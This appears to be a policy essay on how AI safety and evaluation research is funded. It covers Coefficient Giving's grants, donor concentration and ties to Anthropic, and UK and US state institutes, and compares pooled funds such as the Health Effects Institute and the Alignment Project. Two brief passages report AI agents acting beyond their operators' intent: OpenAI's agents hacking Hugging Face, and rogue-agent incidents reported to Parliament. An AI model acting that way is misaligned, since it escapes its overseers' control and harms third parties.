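An evaluator that turns down company money usually asks a donor instead. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, thinks donors are the right people to ask. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he argues that AI moves faster than governments, so someone has to build technical expertise before regulators are ready to use it. He says of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". In his view, donors can pay now for experts whom regulators can hire later. He adds that existing government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

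Cari Tuna, who supplies most of Coefficient's money with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, argues more generally in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that donors have more freedom than governments or businesses to back work that may fail or take decades to produce results. Governments have to justify their spending to voters, she says, and businesses answer to shareholders.

Coefficient Giving's early grants give this some support. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project grew into MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and Coefficient Giving cites MATS's report that over 80% of former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.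 A government department seems unlikely to have made that grant in 2019. But Berger chose this example from a decade of grants, so it doesn't show how often early grants fail. Tuna's argument is also uncomfortable because voters can't remove a donor whose decisions they oppose.

### How the largest grants work

Tuna and Moskovitz give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff. Coefficient's grantmakers investigate proposals and recommend grants, which Good Ventures can approve or reject.

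Redwood Research shows how a grantee can grow under this system. It studies AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is working against its users. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, first gave Redwood four grants totalling $9.4 million, then $10.7 million over 18 months, all as core funding. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, and the later recommendation of more than $70 million over two years works out at about five times the yearly rate of the 18-month grant.

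In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood was one of the two main outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. It had suitable staff because donors had paid for years of research that had no customer, the kind of work Berger thinks philanthropy should fund.

Resolution began in June 2026 and announced its $160 million grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Securing the grant took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Of the total, $108 million is unconditional. At GovAI's cost of roughly $300,000 per post a year, that would fund 360 person-years of work. Resolution's higher pay and computing needs might halve that to 180 person-years, or 60 people for three years.

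The conditions on the other $52 million don't concern what the researchers find. Resolution's stated purpose is to make progress on alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard, so it could report discouraging results and still have done what it promised. It can also pass on a small part of the base to researchers elsewhere.

### What long and flexible money buys

The best evidence that the terms of a grant affect research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder. The institute funds scientists and lets them change projects. Its appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment had time to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research,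 typically gave three- to five-year grants for defined projects, and a scientist whose project had failed would struggle to get the grant renewed.

Azoulay and his co-authors compared how output changed over time for 73 Howard Hughes investigators who started between 1993 and 1995 and for 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the Howard Hughes group.

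One study estimated that a Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. We would expect both increases if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

The comparison is limited because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute didn't choose scientists at random, and its reviewers may have spotted promise that didn't show up in publication records. An appointment also brought more money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of long, flexible terms. The scientists already had university posts and established laboratories, unlike the staff of a new institute. The results support the view that patient funding encourages ambitious work, but they don't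 show whether a grantee will criticise its funder.

AI safety grants may also be too short to count as patient funding. Redwood's grants of 18 months and two years are shorter than the NIH grants in the study. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, which only just reaches the NIH range. The $22.7 million Epoch received in October is a third of that sum, which suggests Coefficient commits the money a year at a time. These grants are large and flexible, but a researcher who wants to spend five years on a risky idea would still depend on a renewal.

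### One funder's priorities

When one funder provides most of a field's money, its preferences can decide what the field studies. Grantees saw this in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that working in so many areas had overstretched its leaders, and stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff.

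The announcement didn't list the areas. Berger gave one example in a forum post, *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*. His staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. A commenter listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, later confirmed in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Good Ventures also didn't see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, though he added that the boundaries were fuzzy.

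Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that in the months after the group lost this funding, another foundation, the Navigation Fund, promised to keep the insect work going through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. The writer believed, more speculatively, that the group had also lost significant money for research on digital sentience. It had raised some replacement funds but had no long-term commitments.

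Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue, was closer to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million in support over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes Lightcone as saying that, as far as it knows, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong well worth funding. Lightcone had lost two of its three biggest funders and turned to the public for donations. It is still operating, and Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows about $1.5 million raised towards a goal of $2 million.

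Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, blames Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argues that a project had to be *obviously* safe for Good Ventures' image, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledge that the episode is one-sided.

In the discussion under Berger's post, Moskovitz said "PR risk" was too narrow a term for his concerns. Funding a controversial area also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He couldn't know every grantee, but he felt responsible for what they did. When Habryka suggested leaving the judgement to the grantmakers, he replied, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." Tuna, by contrast, says trusting expert grantmakers is a big part of how the couple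 deal with uncertainty. The two statements can both be true, since Good Ventures accepts most of what Coefficient recommends, but a grantee can still lose its funding even if every expert at Coefficient supports it.

Defenders of Good Ventures can point out that the cuts were small and that donors are entitled to choose what they support. The cuts were also based on topics and associations, and none of these cases involved a grantee that had published an unwelcome finding. Berger apologised to grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", and Moskovitz said he wanted more funders too. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

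This is a good defence of Good Ventures' motives, but the problem remains. Five per cent of a large donor's giving can be most of a small organisation's income, and more than a year passed before the partial reversal. The effect can also spread to organisations that haven't lost any money, if they avoid topics that might deter the donor. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that his decisions were having a chilling effect, though he hadn't intended one and said he would try to reduce it. The main loss to analytic independence is the freedom to choose questions.

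### Personal and financial ties to AI companies

Some of the field's main donors and grantmakers have had close ties to Anthropic:

- **Holden Karnofsky** co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped to lead it until 2023. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic himself in early 2025.
- **Dustin Moskovitz** invested in Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He has reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle since then.
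- **Jaan Tallinn**, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the same round. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy disclosed some of Karnofsky's ties before Anthropic existed. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it stated on the grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy. The disclosure was unusually frank, but Karnofsky still took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

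In a footnote to his 2025 letter, Berger disclosed that his wife had joined MATS, which Coefficient funds, as a research manager. He didn't say in the footnote whether he now stays out of decisions about MATS.

A donor who moves shares in a company into a nonprofit still has a reason to want the company to do well, because a more valuable stake means more money for causes they care about. Personal ties are harder to deal with because they remain after the shares are transferred. Grantmakers with friends at Anthropic may find its view of AI safety more reasonable than an outsider would and choose grantees who share it, even if no one intends to protect the company.

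However, there is no public example of Coefficient punishing a grantee for criticising Anthropic. METR, which received money originally from Coefficient, published its doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. Karnofsky no longer works at Coefficient, and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, long before Anthropic existed. Chen's suspicion that this fortune now depends heavily on AI companies matters more for the stability of the funding. A harder test of Coefficient's independence would be whether it would give large grants to groups that want Anthropic to stop building more capable models.

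When Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Berger said that Coefficient didn't have the same personal stake as others in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which works on many of the same issues and has hired one of his colleagues. Berger reasonably answers the charge of taking sides between the two companies, but he says less about Coefficient's future donors. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and as one of the two main places where people expect newly rich AI staff to donate.

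Coefficient has been trying to rely less on Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes how it began supporting other donors on a large scale in 2024, as Good Ventures approached the rate of giving that would use up the founders' fortune in their lifetimes. In 2025 other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed, more than double their 2024 total, while Good Ventures provided about four-fifths. The new name, adopted that November, reflects the change. These figures cover every cause, and the multi-donor funds that Tuna mentions focus on lead poisoning and economic growth, not AI safety.

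If many of the next donors come from Anthropic, Coefficient will depend less on one couple's preferences and more on one company's success. An evaluator with a rule like METR's would have to check whether an Anthropic employee had directed any of a grant's money.

### Too few people to evaluate grants

The main limit on Coefficient's giving is staff time rather than money, according to the head of its AI safety grantmaking. In 2025 its technical safety team made more than 200 grants, worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million the year before. In late November the team had only three grant investigators. If they had shared the work equally all year, each would have handled more than one grant a week. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

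A shortage of evaluators means that good proposals wait or are not properly assessed, and it also affects which organisations receive money. Resolution's one grant was worth slightly more than all of the technical team's grants in 2025, and it surely took far less work than 200 separate investigations. A busy grantmaker therefore has reason to prefer large grants to people with a strong reputation, like Resolution's founder, over many small grants to strangers. Such a grantmaker could easily have overlooked MATS in 2019. Berger acknowledges that helping to create new organisations takes far more work per dollar at first than expanding existing ones, though it can bring greater benefits later.

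The shortage could soon matter more. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. Only part of this would go to AI safety, but even 5% would be $1.85 billion, about as much as all the funding Manifund expects for 2026.

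Coefficient is responding by hiring more people and making decisions faster. Berger planned to add about 70 staff in 2026 across all causes. Hazell reports that the technical team's giving grew almost in proportion to its headcount, while the estimated impact of each dollar stayed about the same. That suggests good projects had been going unfunded because there weren't enough staff to assess them, although the impact estimate comes from the funder itself.

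Fast approval also carries risks. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Quick approval helps a new organisation that is trying to hire. But a second approver who knows the same people as the grantmaker may not notice a conflict of interest, and there may be no third person to ask about it.

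## Paying for the work with public money

One argument for state funding of AI safety work is that governments, unlike donors, answer to voters. Another is that knowledge about AI safety is close to what economists call a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. If a published test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, everyone benefits from the warning. Each possible payer therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, so too little of this work gets done.

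The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used taxpayers' money to develop Inspect, its open-source software for testing AI models, which Americans use free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it.

Taxation solves the waiting problem within a country, because no taxpayer can leave others to pay. It also keeps each person's share small, since AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year is less than £1 per person in the UK. But part of the benefit is private, because a company learns about flaws in its own product when the state tests it. A levy on AI companies would make them pay for that part.

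Public bodies also have to answer for what they do. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament about several cases of AI agents going beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026) acknowledged in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI itself had reported one of them. Kahn (2026) had already asked, in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, whether the institute was reducing risks or adding new ones.

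Scrutiny by MPs can be slow. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, though AISI did give evidence to MPs in October. Donors do not have to answer letters from MPs.

### Four ways for a state to pay

The state can employ researchers itself, award grants, buy a service or support an outside body for many years. Each arrangement gives ministers a different kind of control.

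| Arrangement | What the government controls | How it can stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Institute inside government | Remit, budget, pay and usually publication | Ministers decide to |
| Research grants judged by peers | The total and the broad topics | It closes the programme or cancels grants |
| Contract for a service | The task and the product | It ends the contract or lets it expire |
| Core grant to an outside body | The sum, and sometimes board appointments | It leaves the grant out of the next budget |

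The AI Security Institute (AISI) is an institute of the first type. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's spending plans (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million but gave no timetable (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spent this evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

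Ministers are close to the institute's leadership and its findings. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Two months later, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this to MPs and promised to release the letter, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), and his office published it that afternoon. But the decision to publish was his, and the warning supported his plan to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, so the release doesn't show whether he would publish a letter criticising one of his own policies.

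Public funding doesn't necessarily exclude company support, either. The Treasury's plan includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is also to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

With peer-reviewed grants, politicians set the overall budget and other researchers judge the proposals. British law has recognised this division, known as the Haldane principle, since 2017. UKRI, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, though only some of that will concern safety. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI fund that offers up to £200,000 (about $270,000) per project. That is slightly less than GovAI spends on one post in a year, so a grant of this size can pay for a study but not sustain an institute.

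A contract gives an organisation less freedom to choose its research question, because the government is buying something it has already decided it needs. Under one such contract, METR helps the European AI Office develop its approach and technical methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. An evaluator can do this work honestly and still have little say over what it works on next. The contract suits METR partly because it provides only a small share of METR's income.

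### Long-term support for outside bodies

The United States has a legal category, the federally funded research and development centre, for outside organisations that do long-term research for the government. An agency may sponsor one when neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet a research need as well. RAND runs several, including Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force and the Arroyo Center for the Army.

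The sponsor and the operator sign an agreement that sets out the centre's purpose. It can last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more each time. Before renewing, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre and how well the centre has performed. The review covers the centre's objectivity and independence as well as its familiarity with the sponsor's needs, and these qualities can conflict.

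A centre gets unusual access to government and company data, including trade secrets, and in return must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It can't use this information to compete with private firms, and generally can't bid against them for ordinary federal work. The agreement must also state whether the centre may work for anyone besides the sponsor.

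These rules would suit an AI evaluator that needs to see confidential models. They would also prevent the conflict of interest that critics see in Apollo Research's plan to sell software to companies it might evaluate. But the rules apply to the centre and not necessarily to everything its parent does. RAND has taken money from Coefficient Giving for other work, for example.

A sponsoring agreement gives a centre a stable role but less freedom than core funding. The sponsor usually agrees a research programme with the centre and pays for that, so it keeps a lot of influence over which questions the centre studies. Congress also limits how much technical work the defence centres can do each year.

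Sweden gives an outside body more freedom. Its parliament set up the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1966 as an independent foundation to study conflict, arms and disarmament. SIPRI receives a core grant with its own line in the state budget and raises money for particular projects from other governments and foundations. The government appoints the chair of SIPRI's board, but the board and the director decide what the institute studies.

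The Swedish government is SIPRI's main funder, but its grant evidently doesn't stop SIPRI from publishing arms trade figures that include Sweden's exports. These figures are, however, less awkward for a government than a finding that one of its policies is dangerous.

Parliament votes on the Swedish grant every year, so SIPRI has less contractual protection than an American centre with a five-year agreement. Its security comes mostly from custom, as governments of the left and right have kept up the grant for six decades. No AI safety organisation has existed long enough to test whether governments would support it as consistently.

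### New names and new remits

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. He told Parliament that the institute's priorities had not changed, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

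Some of this was presentation, since AISI has continued to study subjects beyond weapons and crime, including how chatbots persuade people. But a minister had said publicly that certain questions were for others to handle, and staff who wanted to study bias in AI models could hardly have missed the message.

The American change went further. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to concentrate on national security risks, assess the AI systems of foreign rivals and resist what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI soon published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation may be sound, but the choice of subject followed the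 new government's priorities.

By 2026 AISI was much better funded than CAISI. AISI's extra £120 million is worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the same exchange rate, its basic £60 million is about $80 million, eight times CAISI's $10 million.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House of Representatives committee unanimously backed a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money through separate spending bills. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its third name.

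AISI has survived better. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it going. One of them, Burnham, credited Sunak with founding it. Its larger problem in 2026 came from the White House, which, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

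AISI had no legal way to insist on access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this lack of statutory powers as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. Such powers would strengthen AISI's position with companies, but they wouldn't stop ministers from changing its leaders or remit.

### Pay and staff

Governments find it hard to match what AI companies pay. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, using special allowances to top up ordinary civil service salaries. This was generous for the civil service but well below what the same people could earn at a frontier company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has nevertheless brought excellent technical people into government, and call those staff its most critical asset.

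People may accept lower pay for the mission, the access or the influence. An institute could therefore lose staff if its remit changes, even if its budget does not. Lower pay also makes an offer from a company harder to refuse, which raises the same conflict that Bak-Coleman described for private evaluators.

CAISI has both problems and less money. At GovAI's cost per post, $10 million would fund about 33 people, roughly METR's size. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Fall left in July after three months and the head of NIST took over temporarily. An official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim, but two temporary directors in a row are a poor basis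 for long-term research.

### Cancelled research grants

Peer review protects a researcher from political choices when an agency awards a grant, but not necessarily afterwards. In 2025 the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled thousands of grants that had already passed review. The NSF said it was ending awards that no longer matched its priorities, including work on diversity and misinformation. Federal rules allowed agencies to include a clause in grants permitting termination on roughly these grounds.

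Few of these grants concerned AI safety, so their cancellation is evidence about the risks of federal grants rather than hostility to the field. An AI safety group with a three-year federal grant would have faced the same risk. Researchers and several states sued the NIH, and in June 2025 a judge ruled many of its cancellations unlawful. In August, however, the Supreme Court allowed the NIH to keep withholding the money while the case continued, because claims for grant money probably belonged in a different court. Even if a laboratory wins after a year of litigation, it may have lost its staff while waiting for the money.

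That same month President Trump ordered agencies to give political appointees a role in reviewing new grants and to make future grants easier to cancel. Congress has been more protective of budgets, cutting the NSF's 2026 budget by only about 3% after the White House proposed cutting it by more than half. Even so, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

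### Do laws, long budgets and separate boards help?

Defenders of public funding reply that a government can limit its own power over an institute by establishing it in law, promising it several years' money and giving control to a board at arm's length from ministers. These protections help, but their record is mixed.

The law that founded the US Institute of Peace gave it a good case in court but didn't keep it running. Congress created the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit and restricted the president's power to dismiss its board. In March 2025 the administration removed most of the board anyway, took over the headquarters and dismissed nearly all the staff. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court let the administration resume control in June while the case went on.

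Long agreements have done somewhat better, although they protect the role more than the organisation or its income, and a five-year agreement doesn't guarantee work for the full term. RAND ran a science policy centre for the White House from the early 1990s until 2003, when the NSF chose another nonprofit to operate it. In spring 2025 MITRE, which runs several federally funded centres, announced more than 400 redundancies after the administration cancelled over $28 million of its contracts.

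British multi-year budgets can also change after they are set. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that disappoints. AISI's planned budget was flat in cash terms until 2029/30, so any inflation would have cut it in real terms, but ministers then added £120 million. Political attention led to that increase and could also lead to cuts.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, including some on AI safety, has stronger protection. The law that created it in 2022 prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, and its own board runs it. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. ARIA has had independence and growth so far, but no government has yet tried to get rid of it.

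A public body can be independent of ministers and still have close ties to companies. In 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who leads the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in her letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too serious for a chair to manage by staying out of particular decisions. An AI safety body with ARIA's legal protections would also need a rule about company ties like METR's, and the rule would have to cover its leaders.

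## Pooling money from governments, companies and donors

When governments fund AI safety research, taxpayers pay to study risks that AI companies create. Many people think the companies should pay, just as a factory should pay to clean up its own waste. But a company that pays an evaluator directly can pick one it expects to be lenient. Supporters of pooled funds want companies to pay without choosing who studies them. Even Anthropic, which is paying for its own evaluators through Accenture, thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Private donors can also pool money among themselves, but then the companies don't pay.

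A well-designed pool works like this:

1. Companies, governments and donors pay into a single fund, ideally for several years at a time.
2. An independent board sets the research agenda. Contributors may suggest topics, but the board decides.
3. Experts choose the projects through an open competition.
4. A separate panel reviews the results, because experts who picked a project may be slow to admit that it failed.
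5. The fund publishes every result, and no contributor can veto or edit one.

Under these rules, a company that dislikes a report can't cut off funding to the evaluator who wrote it. If a company that supplies a fifth of the money leaves, the fund has a fifth less for everyone, including researchers the company likes. Economists have tested part of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they paid pollution auditors from a central fund.

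### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has pooled money in this way since 1980 to fund research on how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and the companies that make vehicles and engines pay roughly equal shares of the cost of its main programme.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) grew out of distrust between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers. In 1977 Congress required the companies to test the health effects of their emissions, and soon EPA and the industry were producing competing research. Dan Greenbaum, who later became HEI's president, calls this "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). The head of EPA and the companies' chief executives then agreed to jointly fund research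 that both sides could trust.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the Health Effects Institute's board, none of whom may be affiliated with a sponsor. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes what the committees do. The research committee consults widely on priorities and invites proposals. Outside experts score these, the committee picks the best, and the board approves the choice. Independent auditors check some studies midway, including those likely to affect regulation. The review committee then examines each finished report and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

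Sponsors can suggest ideas and comment on draft calls for proposals, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing the research. They have some influence through the board, because EPA and the industry can each block a candidate they consider hostile, though neither can fill the board with allies.

HEI's best-known case involved two studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. The Harvard Six Cities Study (1993) followed about 8,000 adults, and the American Cancer Society study (1995) followed about 550,000. EPA relied on both when it tightened its air pollution standards in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the findings and wanted the underlying data, which included confidential medical information. HEI could help settle the dispute because its researchers could check the data without making them public.

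According to the Health Effects Institute, a team led by Daniel Krewski first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. In the Six Cities sample, it found two errors in 250 dates of death and two in 250 causes of death. Records of exposure to dust at work were less accurate, with 14 discrepancies in 249 questionnaires. The team then tested whether other reasonable statistical methods would change the results.

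The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) confirmed the main findings. But it also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, and that in the larger study the link weakened when the team took sulphur dioxide into account.

Vehicle makers had helped to pay for a report that strengthened the case for regulating them, which is good evidence that they couldn't control the result. The report is weaker evidence of HEI's independence from EPA, because it supported EPA's position. An HEI experiment provides some evidence of that independence. It exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found no clear harm to the heart or blood vessels, which was more convenient for industry than for a regulator.

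### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

Good rules haven't given HEI a secure income. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records an award of $25 million for 2015–2020. The award for September 2025 to August 2030 is $15 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants. The average award per year fell from $5 million to $3 million, before adjusting for inflation. If the vehicle makers insisted on paying no more than EPA, HEI would lose two dollars for every dollar EPA cut.

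HEI was already spending more than it received. Its tax filing for the year to June 2025 shows income of $13.3 million and spending of $15.7 million (990finder, *Health Effects Institute*). This was its third deficit in a row. Its net assets had fallen from $11 million in June 2022 (ProPublica, *Health Effects Institute*) to $5.9 million. Deficits of $2.5 million a year would use up the rest in less than two and a half years.

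The 2026 federal budget could have made this worse. The White House asked for $4.16 billion for EPA as a whole, less than half of the agency's previous budget. In the request, EPA (2025) criticised "ineffective passthrough funding", a phrase that could easily describe HEI, which passes almost half of its spending on to other researchers. But the bill that the two chambers of Congress released in January 2026 cut EPA's science account by only 1.57%, according to the Environmental Council of the States (ECOS, 2026). Neither figure determines HEI's funding, but they show how much its prospects depend on a political argument about EPA.

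The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is still starting new work. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) announces studies for 2026 on satellite measurements of air quality, as well as an award for an early-career researcher.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

A pooled fund can also serve its contributors' interests. In January 1954, American tobacco companies announced in newspaper advertisements that they would jointly fund research on smoking and health. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped design the body they created, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

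On paper the council had one of HEI's main protections, a board of respected scientists who advised on grants. Many of the grants paid for genuine research, but much of it concerned the general biology of cancer and other diseases rather than the harm cigarettes did. This let the companies tell the public for decades that scientists were still investigating. The companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" without going through the board, often to support researchers whose work or testimony might help in court.

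The companies agreed to close the council in their 1998 settlements with American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking and that the council had taken part.

The council's history suggests that an expert panel protects research only if contributors can't bypass it or set its agenda. The mix of contributors matters too. Every company that funded the council wanted to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. EPA and the vehicle makers, however, often want opposite answers from HEI, so each has a reason to watch the other.

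### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and announced another £12 million when it named the first 60 grants. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, several charities and investors, and four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Contributors can offer computing power or venture capital as well as grants.

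OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money doesn't influence how the project selects research. This is believable because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI joined, so its money mainly allowed the project to fund more of them. A company that joined before a new round would have more opportunity to influence the topics.

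The Alignment Project is less independent than HEI in other ways. AISI runs it from inside a government department and depends on the goodwill of OpenAI and other companies for access to their models. AISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the project's contributors, even if none of them interferes with a grant. The project has an expert advisory board, but its website lists no separate panel to review finished work.

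The government also doesn't balance the companies the way EPA balances the vehicle makers. Ministers want AI to be safe, but they also want the industry to grow. When it launched the project, the UK government said that solving alignment would "maintain Britain's competitive edge as a leader in AI". A government and a company that both want the industry to grow might prefer research that makes AI easier to sell over research that could justify stopping its development.

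The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, which can pay a small team for a year or two. Applications are closed, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to the project's website, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the project began, now leads Resolution, which has a single grant from Coefficient Giving more than four times as large as the project's whole pool.

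### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit. Its money came from the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. They contributed just over $10 million in total, less than GovAI spent in 2025.

At first the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* presented Meridian as an independent administrator. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum is the contributors' own association, so the fund no longer has an outside administrator.

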